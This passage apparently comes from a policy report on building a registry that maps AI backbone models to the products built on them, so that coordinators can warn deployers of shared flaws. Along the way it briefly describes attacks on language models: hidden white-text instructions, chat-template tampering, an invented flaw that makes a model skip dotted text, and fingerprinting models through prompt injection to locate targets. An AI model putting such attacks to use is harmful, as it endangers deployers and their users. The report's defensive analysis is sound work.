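The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early-warning system, but the warning goes to the authorities, and neither article requires anyone to alert other companies that use the same backbone. A serious incident also has to involve harm, such as an injury or a breach of fundamental rights. No report is therefore required when a researcher shows that an assistant follows instructions in white text before anyone has used the trick.

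The Commission will receive both kinds of report, so it will be well placed to notice patterns. If hiring tools from three companies failed in the same way, it could ask whether they shared a model. But the 2026 amendments give the AI Office direct supervision mainly over products whose maker also developed the model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. Those makers are the least likely to need a registry, because the people who know about the flaw work for the same business. National authorities will still supervise most products built on another company's model.

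There may not be many reports to compare for some time. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (September 2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for reports about high-risk systems, but the amendments later postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until those rules begin to apply in December 2027.

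### A public database without the model's name

The EU database of high-risk systems looks much more like a registry. It should be free, machine-readable and searchable by keyword, according to a recital of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what a provider must enter and keep up to date:

- its name, address and contact details
- the product's trade name and whether it is still on the market
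- the intended purpose, and the components and functions that the system supports
- a short description of the data it uses and how it works
- the EU countries where it is available
- in most cases, the instructions for use

The form has no field for the underlying model. A provider might name the model in the instructions or in its description of how the system works, and a keyword search of the description would then find it. But a provider could also fill in the form properly by writing that the product "uses a large language model to rank applications". A coordinator who searched for Llama would find only the providers that had chosen to mention it, and couldn't tell how many others used it.

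This omission is frustrating because public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register and link their entry to the provider's. With one more field naming the backbone, a coordinator could find the hiring tools built on a particular backbone and then the public bodies that use those tools. The 2026 amendments instead removed two fields from the shorter form for systems that are exempt from high-risk treatment.

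Even with the extra field, many products would be missing. The legal-research assistant would probably be one of them, because the high-risk category covers AI that helps courts research and apply the law, but not a tool that helps private lawyers summarise contracts. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are also exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

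### Exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, so it would apply to a program like Harrow's. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to notify a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

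It must also inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. This duty is the strongest legal evidence against the fourth premise, because it requires warnings to downstream users. If a backbone counts as a product under the Act, its developer would have to warn the companies that use it. But the duty begins only once attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, and a developer still can't warn users it doesn't know about.

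From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, even if the component is free software. Harrow would have to tell the maintainers of pdfread about the bug, but not the other companies that ship the library. The CVE Program's notification rules don't require Harrow to tell those companies either.

Many AI products would fall at least partly outside the Act. It excludes cloud services that someone other than the product's manufacturer designed and is responsible for, so it probably doesn't cover a hosted model that the product calls through an API. Disclosure by cloud companies is still largely voluntary. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* reports that these companies do not fully disclose flaws they can fix without any action by customers, and that when a researcher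 finds a flaw in one company's cloud, nobody systematically checks whether the others have it too.

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials covering at least the product's top-level components. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, and the Act doesn't specify whether a model's weights count as a software component.

National authorities can request the SBOMs for a whole category of products to study how much the EU depends on particular components. They may share their findings with the authorities of other countries only in anonymous, aggregated form. Such a study might show that four in ten products of some type contain the same model, but the shared findings would not identify the makers a coordinator has to contact.

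### The register that banks and insurers keep

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep a register, in a standard format, of all their contracts with suppliers of information technology services. The table shows the main parts of the register and what each could reveal about a backbone.

| Part of the register | What the firm records | Would it reveal the backbone? |
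|---|---|---|
| Contract | Reference number, dates and the parts of the firm that use the service | No |
| Supplier | Name, identification code, country and parent company | Only the developer's name, if the firm buys from it directly |
| Service | A type chosen from a fixed list, and where the supplier keeps the data | No, because the list has no type for AI models |
| Business function | What the service supports, and whether that function is critical or important | No |
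| Supply chain | Certain subcontractors, ranked by their distance from the firm | Possibly the developer's name |
| Risk assessment | How hard the supplier would be to replace, and any exit plan | No |

Suppose a bank buys document analysis from a start-up, which gets its model from a cloud company that resells access on behalf of the developer. In the bank's register, the start-up has rank 1, the cloud company rank 2 and the developer rank 3. However, the bank has to list subcontractors only when the service supports a critical or important function, and only those whose failure would disrupt the service or make it less secure. If the bank uses the same service to sort marketing letters, it needs to list only the start-up.

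The register also lists companies rather than models, so the model behind a supplier's service would not normally appear by name. An entry for Google doesn't show whether the supplier uses one of Google's language models or only its data storage. If the start-up runs a copy of an open-weight model on its own machines, it may have no contract with the developer, in which case the developer wouldn't be listed either.

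Supervisors have nevertheless used the registers to find shared dependencies. In 2025 the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets collected the registers through national supervisors. They assessed how many financial firms relied on each supplier, how important those firms and the functions it supported were, and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, which put those companies under direct EU oversight. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. Banks may still depend heavily on AI developers, because they can buy access to those developers' models through the listed cloud companies.

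This is good evidence that a large registry can reveal dependencies that no firm could have seen alone. Thousands of firms filled in the same form and used standard codes for their suppliers, so supervisors could add up the results. This took a legal duty and an industry used to detailed supervision, and makers of ordinary software have neither. The registers are also confidential, so a finder cannot search them. They reach the EU authorities only once a year, so a company that changed its supplier last month may still appear under the old one.

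### Why supervisors want to see shared models

Financial supervisors worry that many firms could suffer the same failure at once. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system. Shelby reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified reliance on a few model providers as a possible systemic risk in April 2025. Official surveys had found that about three-quarters of UK financial firms used AI, and that roughly a sixth of the uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are often built. When Shelby wrote in July 2026, commentators expected the Treasury to designate big AI and cloud providers, but it had not yet done so.

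Shelby argues that individual firms cannot see a dependence they share with the rest of the industry, and may not even see their own. In one of the paper's invented examples, a firm uses the same outside model in a customer-service assistant, several internal tools and a system that checks new customers' documents. Each use may not be critical on its own, but a failure of the model would affect all of them at once. DORA's rule on subcontractors is weak here because, if a firm assesses each function separately and finds none of them critical, its register need not trace any of the services back to the model they share.

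Companies often divide the relevant knowledge internally, too. According to Shelby, the staff who check whether models are accurate and fair rarely share a register with the staff who keep services running. Firms also buy products for other reasons that happen to contain AI, and nobody adds that AI to the register. Shelby recommends a register of AI dependencies for each important business service, but a coordinator needs one organized by model. The paper supports its argument with worked examples but does not measure how often firms miss a shared model.

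Insurers looking for a backup service have a related problem, because services from different vendors can rest on the same underlying model, as Blier-Wong (2026) points out in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*. For example, an insurer might use a model that judges from satellite images how well houses would withstand a storm, but misreads one type of construction. If the insurer switches to another vendor that uses the same model, it will get the same mistake. To avoid this, it has to trace each service back to its pretrained components.

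Insurers that use the same model may still have different losses. Blier-Wong notes that they cover different properties, fine-tune the model differently and feed the results into their own calculations. The paper proposes an experiment to measure how much of the shared error remains after each insurer's fine-tuning, but the experiment has not been run. The measurement matters because a flaw in a shared model can have little effect on some products built on it. One of the three robot policies that Pang and colleagues tested barely reacted to attacks built from its backbone.

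A single model failure can bankrupt an insurer that covers other companies' AI losses if its customers all use that model. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of making a claim in a given year, so it expects ten claims a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than 30. If all the customers use one model and claims arise only when it fails, there is a 99 per cent chance of no claims and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. The average is still ten, but an insurer with only enough money for 30 claims would go bankrupt if the model failed.

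Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found no product that publicly offered to cover the combined losses of many customers when a model they all use fails. They worked from public material such as product pages rather than signed policies, so private arrangements may exist. They expect insurers to cap their cover for such losses or exclude them. An insurer that wanted a separate cap for each model would have to ask its customers which models they use, and might end up with a partial registry.

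Supervisors and insurers therefore have their own reasons to want a record of shared backbones, but their needs differ from a coordinator's. A supervisor measuring concentration can work with yearly figures and rough categories, and may only need to know that 60 banks depend on one developer. A coordinator needs the exact model version and a monitored contact address.

### The FDA's list of medical devices

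The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. Each entry gives the device's name, its maker, the date of the decision, a submission number, and the medical field and product category. A hospital can look up a scanner that uses AI to detect strokes, but the entry doesn't identify the model inside.

In 2025 the FDA said it would explore ways to tag devices that incorporate foundation models, from language models to models that combine text and images. It did not commit to tagging them or set a date, so the plan is weak evidence that a usable record will follow. A tag would narrow the search for affected devices, but unless it named the model and version, hospitals and coordinators would still have to ask each maker for them.

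The FDA may already hold some of this information. US law requires the maker of a new internet-connected medical device to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in its application, listing commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. If makers include models in these lists, the FDA could search its files for a backbone and contact the companies directly. But the law doesn't specifically mention models, and it doesn't require makers to publish their SBOMs.

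### The instruments compared

The fourth premise holds up fairly well for closed products, because none of these instruments gives a coordinator a list of products that use a particular backbone. Some of the information is already held elsewhere, though. A bank may have recorded the developer's name, a device maker may have told the FDA which components it uses, and the provider of a hiring tool will have entered its contact details in a public database. A small change to an existing form, such as adding a field for the backbone to the EU database, could serve part of a registry's purpose, but it would not identify the many products outside the high-risk category.

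| Instrument | Who must tell whom | About what | By when | Searchable by backbone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model documentation | Model developers tell product makers, with an exception for most open models | Capabilities, limitations and technical details | Keep up to date; no deadline for flaws | No |
| AI Act, serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems tell national authorities; developers of systemic-risk models tell the AI Office | Serious harm | 2, 10 or 15 days for high-risk systems; "without undue delay" for models | No |
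| AI Act, high-risk database | Providers and public bodies tell the EU and, for most entries, the public | The product, its maker and its purpose | At registration, then keep up to date | Only if the provider happens to name it |
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited vulnerabilities | Manufacturers tell response teams, ENISA and affected users | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting | First warning to authorities within 24 hours, since September 2026 | No |
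| Cyber Resilience Act, faulty components | Manufacturers tell the component's maker or maintainer | Vulnerabilities in the component | On finding one, from December 2027 | No |
| DORA register | Financial firms tell supervisors | Technology suppliers and some subcontractors | Yearly | No; supervisors can search by company |
| FDA device list | The FDA tells the public | Authorised devices that use AI | As the FDA updates the list | No |

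## What a registry would have to record

A coordinator needs to know the exact version of the model a product uses, how the product depends on it, and whom to contact. Adding a field for the underlying model to the EU's database of high-risk systems would not guarantee this, because a provider could enter only "Llama". There seems to be no published design for a registry that would supply all of this information. The nearest proposals either list models without the products built on them, or include products but have no way to send a warning.

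### Designs that come close

The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, called for national registries of large generative models, starting with models slightly more capable than GPT-4. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes such a registry in detail. A developer would have to register an advanced model before releasing it, giving its size, training data, security measures and test results, along with an emergency contact. The developer would also have to report whether the model was still on the market, and confirm or update the entry twice a year.

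A government could use this registry to reach the developer of a backbone model but not its deployers, because listing the model's major clients is optional. McKernon and colleagues would also require companies that use an advanced model to check that its developer has registered it. They propose these checks to enforce registration, but a government could also log them to start a list of deployers.

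Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Ecosystem Graphs* by including products. In March 2023 their manually maintained map linked 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications through 356 dependencies. They compared AI with the car industry, where finding a faulty batch of brakes leads to a recall of the cars that contain them. The US road safety agency has recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966. Bommasani and colleagues saw no reliable way for the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion, or the makers of products built on it, to find out if somebody had poisoned LAION-5B, the image collection used to train the generator.

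Their map could not have been used to deliver the warning. An entry shows who may use a model or product and where users can report problems, but it has no field for a security contact at the company that makes the product. The map covers only prominent or representative cases, and each fact needs a public source, so a company cannot confidentially register which model its product is built on.

### Models and products as a graph

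No standard prescribes the rest, so the requirements have to come from the coordinator's task of notifying the right deployers. The graph, the minimum record and the lookup procedure described here are derived from that task.

The registry is a directed graph, a set of points called nodes joined by arrows called edges. Each node is a model version or a product, and an edge from *u* to *v* means that *v* depends on *u*. Each edge is labelled with the kind of dependence, such as a fine-tune or an API call, and the dates when it began and ended. A backbone's descendants are all the nodes reachable from it by following the arrows. Products can have descendants too. In the Stanford map, OpenAI's GPT-4 API leads to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which in turn leads to Microsoft Word.

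The registry should keep an edge after the dependence ends. Suppose a deployer replaces its backbone in May, and a finder discovers in June that attackers have been exploiting the old backbone since March. The deployer no longer has anything to fix, but it may need to check the work its product did in March and April.

"Built on" is also too vague to describe the link between a model and a product. The robot experiments by Pang and colleagues suggest recording which part of the backbone a product reuses and how heavily its maker retrained it. Sharing only the language model passed on little of the weakness, and heavy retraining removed most of it. Bommasani and colleagues admit that their map shows all dependencies the same way, although they are not equal.

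A larger graph could include datasets, as theirs does. It might then show why several unrelated backbones have the same flaw, but only if the backbones' developers disclosed their training data. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave no details of how the company built its dataset.

### The minimum record

A coordinator needs at least seven pieces of information about each product.

| Field | What the deployer enters | What goes wrong without it |
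|---|---|---|
| Identifier or hash | A code that picks out one model, or one exact file | Two entries for the same model do not match |
| Version | The release the product runs | Warnings go to users of versions without the flaw |
| Kind of dependence | API call, hosted copy, fine-tune, merge, distillation or reuse of a part | The coordinator cannot judge whether the flaw could carry over |
| Access route | The developer's own service, a reseller or a download | Nobody knows who can install a correction |
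| Deployer | The organisation that can change the product | The coordinator has a product name and nobody to approach |
| Security contact | An address that someone monitors | The warning goes to whoever pays the invoices |
| Date last confirmed | The day somebody last checked the entry | A current entry looks the same as an abandoned one |

The deployer should make the entry, because it can find out what its product depends on more easily than a developer can find out who depends on its model. Bommasani and colleagues recorded dependencies from the product's side for this reason. If a product's entry lists a model that nobody has entered, their software creates an empty node for that model. A registry could do the same, so a deployer would not have to wait for its supplier to join.

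Their rules for missing information are also worth copying. "Unknown" means a fact must exist but the annotator doesn't have it, while a blank means nobody tried to fill in the field. The maker of the legal-research assistant could enter "unknown" for the model behind its supplier's service, and a coordinator would then know to ask the supplier.

Confirming entries twice a year, as McKernon and colleagues propose for models, may not be often enough for products. If a deployer changes its backbone once a year on average, at random times, an entry has a 92 per cent chance of still being right one month after the last check and a 61 per cent chance after six months. An automatic reminder whenever the deployer releases a new version of its product might work better than a fixed date.

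### When one name covers many models

"Llama 3" can refer to models of several sizes, to a raw model or one trained to follow instructions, and loosely to later releases such as Llama 3.1 and 3.3. A jailbreak that works on one of these models may fail on another. The Stanford map has a single node for all the models OpenAI introduced as GPT-3, and lists only the size of the largest. According to McKernon and colleagues, those models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

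Bommasani and colleagues grouped related models to keep the map readable, and they can split a node later if a difference turns out to matter. A registry needs a separate node for each version from the start, because nobody knows in advance which difference a future flaw will depend on, and by the time the flaw appears, deployers may have forgotten which version they used. A deployer that knows only that it uses "Llama 3" can still enter the family name, and the coordinator would then ask which version it uses instead of sending a warning.

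When a deployer runs a model itself, a hash can identify which copy it has. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, recommends including one in a bill of materials for an AI system. Its guidelines allow a hash of the weights, of the model file or of related files. In the tampering that Fogel and colleagues demonstrated, the attacker changes the chat template but leaves the weights alone. A hash of the weights would still match the original, which would help a coordinator trace a flaw in the weights but would not reveal the tampering. A hash of the whole file would reveal that the file had changed, but not that the weights were the same, so a registry should record both. Compressing a model changes both hashes, so the compressed copy needs its own node and an edge from the original.

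Customers of a hosted model have no file to hash. Under the G7 guidelines, the author of a bill of materials should write "unknown" when they cannot access the file or the producer gives no version. This leaves the coordinator with only the model's name, and the host can change the weights, filters or built-in instructions without changing that name.

Suppose a product sends requests to a model called "heron-latest" from 10 January to 1 June. On 3 March the host replaces version 2.1 with version 2.2 under the same name. If version 2.1 has a flaw, the product was exposed from 10 January to 3 March, but its deployer may not know this. The host could keep a dated list of what each name referred to, including changes to filters, so that a coordinator could compare the host's dates with the deployer's. Without such a list, the registry can record the name, the host and the dates of use, and the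 coordinator has to ask the host what the name referred to on those dates.

### From a faulty version to a list of people

With these records, the coordinator can look up a flaw in five steps:

1. Establish which versions have the flaw and, if possible, which part of the model it is in.
2. Start from those versions and follow every edge forward until no new nodes appear. List each node once, even if several paths lead to it.
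3. Drop the edges that cannot carry the flaw, and any node with no other path from the affected versions. A malicious command hidden in a model file, for instance, does not reach a product that only calls the model through an API. If there is doubt, keep the edge.
4. Write to the security contact for each remaining node, at whatever stage of the embargo is appropriate. Ask resellers to forward the warning to customers who are not in the registry.
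5. Collect a VEX status for each product, and follow up with those who don't answer. If a reply reveals an unrecorded edge, add it and repeat the search from there.

Heron 2.1 is an invented backbone that reads both text and images. A finder discovers that a flaw in its image encoder makes the model skip a paragraph with a faint pattern of dots printed over it. Someone could print the dots over the penalty clause in a contract. Eight edges connect Heron and seven other nodes.

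| From | To | Kind of dependence | In the registry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 2.1 | Heron-Law, a model for contracts | Fine-tune, image encoder unchanged | Yes |
| Heron 2.1 | Duet, a merged model | Merge | Yes |
| Heron-Law | Duet | Merge | Yes |
| Duet | Docket, a start-up's document-analysis service | Hosted copy | Yes |
| Docket | The legal-research assistant | API call | Yes |
| Heron 2.1 | Nimbus, a cloud company's resale service | Hosted copy | Yes |
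| Nimbus | Claimlens, which reads scanned insurance claims | API call | No |
| Heron 2.1 | Deskmate, a help desk that handles only text | Reuse of the language model alone | Yes |

The coordinator starts at Heron and first finds Heron-Law, Duet, Nimbus and Deskmate. It removes Deskmate, which doesn't use the image encoder. Heron-Law leads to Duet, which is already on the list. Duet leads to Docket, and Docket leads to the assistant. The coordinator then writes to the contacts for Heron-Law, Duet, Docket, the assistant and Nimbus, and asks Nimbus to forward the warning to its customers.

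Heron-Law's maker confirms that its model is affected. The volunteer who published Duet never replies. A warning passed from one supplier to the next would stop there, but the registry lets the coordinator write directly to Docket and the assistant's maker. Nimbus switches to a corrected Heron and forwards the warning. The maker of Claimlens then gets in touch, and the coordinator adds the missing edge.

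Docket's engineers reproduce the attack and block it by converting every page to pure black and white before the model sees it, which removes the faint dots. Docket's status is now "fixed". The assistant is protected too, because it sends all its documents through Docket, but somebody else who runs a copy of Duet is still vulnerable. The coordinator therefore has to know why a product is safe before crossing its descendants off the list.

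### How gaps compound

The lookup found the assistant because deployers had declared every edge on the way to it. Suppose they declare each edge with probability *c*, independently of the others. If only one path leads to a product and it has *k* links, the coordinator finds the product with probability *cᵏ*, which is 51 per cent for three links if *c* is 0.8. The chance shrinks with each link, as it does when intermediaries forward a warning along a chain. To find 90 per cent of the products at three links, deployers would have to declare almost 97 per cent of the edges.

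A second path helps. The shortest path to the assistant runs through Duet and Docket and has three links, but the coordinator can also reach Duet through Heron-Law. The chance of finding Duet by at least one of the two routes is

*1 − (1 − c)(1 − c²)*

or about 93 per cent when *c* is 0.8. The last two links, from Duet to Docket and from Docket to the assistant, have no alternative, so the chance of finding the assistant is 0.93 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 59 per cent. A registry that kept only one parent for each merged model would throw this advantage away.

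Real declarations won't be independent. If careful companies tend to buy from other careful companies, complete paths will be more common than the formula predicts. But *c* will also vary between links, and a complete path can be no more likely than its least likely link. If each of two links between public models has a 95 per cent chance of being declared, and the final link to a commercial service has a 30 per cent chance, the coordinator finds the product only 27 per cent of the time. Uploaders' proper tagging then does little to help, because the link to the closed product is usually missing.

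Out-of-date entries compound in the same way. If deployers declare 80 per cent of the links and 90 per cent of those are still correct, the chance of following three links in a row falls from 51 to 37 per cent.

A deployer can avoid much of this by finding out which backbone is at the start of its chain and declaring it directly. If the assistant's maker had a contract that required the start-up to name the backbone, it could add an edge from Heron to the assistant, and the coordinator would need to follow only that edge. The longer path should stay in the registry, since Docket's filter or Duet's merge may affect whether the flaw reaches the assistant.

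### What AI bills of materials can express

A deployer's AIBOM may already contain most of the information for its registry entry. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the Linux Foundation's SPDX and OWASP's CycloneDX as two widely adopted formats for software inventories. Both have extensions for AI. In 2023, CISA said that AI is software and that SBOMs should therefore include models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

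Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues compared the two formats in *TAIBOM* (2025). Both can list datasets with their hashes and attach known vulnerabilities to software packages. But by their account, neither connects a vulnerability in a training library to the models trained with it. They propose a format that does, by linking data, code, weights and the finished system in a chain of digitally signed records. Their view of the other formats should be read with some caution, because they were arguing for their own. They also warn that "trusted" doesn't mean secure. A signature can show that nobody has altered Heron's weights since its developer signed them, but it wouldn't reveal the flaw in the image encoder, which was there from the start.

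Other proposals aim to fill in the inventory automatically. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, extended CycloneDX for the secure computer systems in which researchers analyse sensitive data. Their software records a hash of the model, notes which libraries load while it runs and looks those libraries up in public vulnerability databases. They report that 96.2 per cent of the vulnerability matches were correct in a simulated system running a cancer-prediction model. The matching covers only software libraries, so it would not find a flaw in the model itself, such as skipping paragraphs with dots over them. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that writes SPDX inventories from the records of a company's development process, but its developers had not yet tried it on real records.

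The G7 guidelines come closest to covering the minimum a registry would have to record. They are voluntary and add to the general list of what an SBOM should contain, which CISA and its partners updated in July 2026.

| Registry field | Nearest element in the G7 guidelines | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier or hash | Model identifier and hash | A hash for hosted models |
| Version | Model version | An answer when the producer gives no version |
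| Kind of dependence | "Includes" or "derived from", plus a description of the model's lineage | A standard list of kinds, and dates |
| Access route | Data flow, which can list outside APIs | A field that identifies any reseller |
| Deployer | System producer | The deployer's name, if another company made the system |
| Security contact | Link to the producer's security.txt file | An address, if the producer has no such file |
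| Date last confirmed | Date of the last change | The date somebody last checked |

The last row is easy to overlook. If nobody has changed an inventory for a year, the product may not have changed either, or its maker may have stopped updating the inventory.

### Why a pile of AIBOMs is not a registry

Suppose every company in the Heron example had a complete AIBOM. The assistant's file could list Docket, Docket's would list Duet, and Duet's would list Heron. Someone would still have to collect the files, as with the SBOMs that JSOF would have needed to trace Treck's code, and then join them so that a search for a model returned the products that contain it.

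Joining the files is difficult because they may identify the same model differently. Docket's file might identify Duet by a commit hash, which marks one saved state of a project's files, while Duet's own file uses a package URL, a standard line of text with the package's name and version. Software cannot match the two unless some record connects them. The G7 guidelines call for authors to include every identifier they have, which makes a match more likely. Even ordinary SBOMs can be inconsistent. Radanliev and colleagues cite research in which different generators produced different inventories for the same software.

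*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a smaller-scale precedent for joining inventories, in which researchers combined SBOM data from Kubernetes, a system for running many packaged programs together, into a graph of how vulnerabilities could spread between the programs. An organisation can do this for systems it controls, but a registry would have to do it for companies that have never dealt with one another.

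The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an SBOM for AI is not enough and should connect to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. But a registry needs far less information than an AIBOM contains, and doesn't need training dataset statistics or a hardware list. A company with a good AIBOM could use software to copy the relevant fields into its registry entry, then add a monitored address and confirm the date.

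## Who would run the registry, who could see it, and what else might work

A company with good records could fill in its registry entry in an afternoon, but it might not want to, because the entry would show anyone with access which model its product depends on. Someone would also have to pay to collect and check thousands of entries. Even if many deployers now get no warning, a registry is worth building only if it protects more products than it endangers, companies join it, and no cheaper measure would reach the same deployers.

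### A map for attackers

An attacker who has found a flaw in a backbone still has to find products built on it, and a public registry would let him look up every registered one. Pang and colleagues, who attacked robots through their ancestor models, concede that concealing the ancestor would shrink the attack surface considerably. Attack patches built from the wrong ancestor did less damage on the one robot policy where the team tried them.

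Many companies name the model their product is built on in advertising or on a public model card, which makes it harder to conceal. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored language models, two security professionals spent ten days reading applications' settings pages and discussion forums to identify which models the applications used. Some applications renamed the model or didn't mention it, so the researchers also searched network traffic for its name.

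An attacker can also identify a product's backbone model from its answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports a test that recognised more than 81.2 per cent of the models derived from each backbone and wrongly matched fewer than 1.5 per cent of others. At those rates, if 200 of 10,000 products used a faulty backbone, the test would find about 162 of them and wrongly match about 147 others. Roughly half the matches would be correct, which is good enough for an attacker.

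The models behind commercial products may be harder to identify. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points out that tests based only on answers are less reliable than tests with access to the model, because answers vary from one run to the next. A company can also disguise one model as another, a risk that *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) examines. Secrecy therefore protects only some products.

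Whether a registry helps or harms depends on how much attackers can already find out. Suppose 1,000 products share a flaw, and an attacker can exploit it in a given product only if he knows the underlying model and the deployer has not yet protected the product. Without a registry, he can identify the underlying model of 30 per cent of the products, and 20 per cent of deployers receive a warning and act on it. With a registry, the share of deployers who receive a warning and act on it rises to 60 per cent.

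| Arrangement | Backbones the attacker can identify | Deployers still unprotected | Products at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registry | 30% | 80% | 240 |
| Public registry | 100% | 40% | 400 |
| Confidential registry | 30% | 40% | 120 |
| Confidential registry that the attacker has stolen | 100% | 40% | 400 |

With these invented figures, a public registry does more harm than good. A confidential one is better than none unless the chance that it is stolen before deployers fix the flaw exceeds 43 per cent. If attackers could already identify more than half of the backbones, even a public registry would reduce the risk.

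The balance also depends on the kind of flaw. Hidden instructions in a contract work on many language models, so an attacker hardly needs to know which one a product uses. If he doesn't need to know at all, 800 products are at risk without a registry and 400 with one, whether or not it is public. The attacker's-map objection is therefore a good reason to keep a registry confidential, but not to go without one.

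### Who could see the entries

There are three main ways to control who can connect a product with its backbone.

| Design | Who can see the connection | What a finder can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Anyone | Look up the products and write to their makers | Attackers can run the same search |
| Register open only to a coordinator | The coordinator's staff | Ask the coordinator to warn the makers | Everything depends on the coordinator's security and speed |
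| Relay | The relay's operator, who may not know the companies' names | Send one notice for the relay to forward | Nobody can follow up with a company that does not respond |

A relay works like a mailing list whose members cannot see one another. The maker of the legal-research assistant would give the relay the name of the assistant's backbone and an address, which could be an alias. A coordinator would send the relay a notice about that backbone and learn only how many addresses received it. This would protect the maker's privacy, but the coordinator could not collect a status for each product or trace the products built on it.

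Attackers are also hard to keep off an anonymous list. The host of a model could give each customer a code proving that it has an account, which the relay could accept instead of a name. With open weights, proof of use does little to keep attackers out, because an attacker can download the model and truthfully claim to run it. An anonymous relay is therefore best for notices that are about to become public or that leave out the details of the attack.

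Researchers already restrict access in a similar way on a small scale. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, publishes its methods, cleaned-up prompts and summary results. Only peer reviewers and the affected providers can see the full transcripts and which provider each model belongs to. A registry of thousands of products would be much harder to protect, since more people would need to use it and more would want to steal it.

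Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, has warned that a central store of unpatched flaws is a "juicy target" for attackers, Cybersecurity Dive reports. She was talking about VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling platform, but a registry of products doesn't have to contain any flaws. If its operator kept flaw reports on a separate system, a thief who stole the list of products would still need a flaw to use against them.

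The designs can also be combined. Products whose makers already advertise their backbone could have public entries, which would reveal nothing new. The coordinator could keep the rest confidential.

### Trade secrets, lawsuits and false alarms

A start-up that charges a high price for what is mostly somebody else's model has a commercial reason to hide this from its customers. A confidential registry entry would keep the information from them, but the start-up might still worry about courts and regulators.

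Banks have a similar worry about Gold Eagle, the US government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting flaws to it could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A registry entry is less damaging than a confirmed flaw, but the registry operator's records would show when the operator warned a company, and lawyers for customers harmed by an attack a month later would want to see that date.

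Only the law can fully remove this risk, and the US protections are uncertain. When Gold Eagle started, the main legal protections for companies that share security information were set to expire on 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The US government has also revived a council in which infrastructure companies discuss threats with officials, but without the liability protection its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. A court could therefore order a registry's operator to hand over an entry even if the operator had promised confidentiality.

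Small deployers would spend more time on the warnings than on the registry entry. If an entry takes three hours to prepare and half an hour to confirm each quarter, a company spends five hours on it in the first year. If the company also receives 12 warnings and spends two days testing its product after each, that takes 24 working days, or about a tenth of an engineer's year. This would strain a start-up with three engineers, though a large bank would barely notice it. If only a quarter of the warnings applied to the company's product, 18 of the 24 days would be spent on false alarms.

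Security teams already receive more warnings than they can use. Jay Gazlay, who works on vulnerability management at CISA, said in October 2026 that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports a finding by the security company VulnCheck that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of newly numbered flaws. That figure covers only known attacks, mostly on ordinary software, but an operator that forwarded every report about a backbone would probably still waste a lot of its members' time.

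A well-designed registry could reduce the waste. The operator could skip products that don't use the faulty part of the backbone, save minor flaws for a monthly summary, and send a ready-made test with each urgent warning. If the test reduced two days' work to two hours, the start-up would lose three days a year instead of 24.

Out-of-date entries also cause false alarms, but these are easy to correct because a company that has stopped using the backbone can say so in a one-line reply. Missing a company that has adopted the backbone without updating its entry is worse, because nothing in the registry would reveal the error.

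### What would make a company register

Much of the benefit of registration goes to a deployer's customers, who usually can't see whether the deployer has registered. The deployer needs its own reason to register, and the most obvious is to hear about flaws early.

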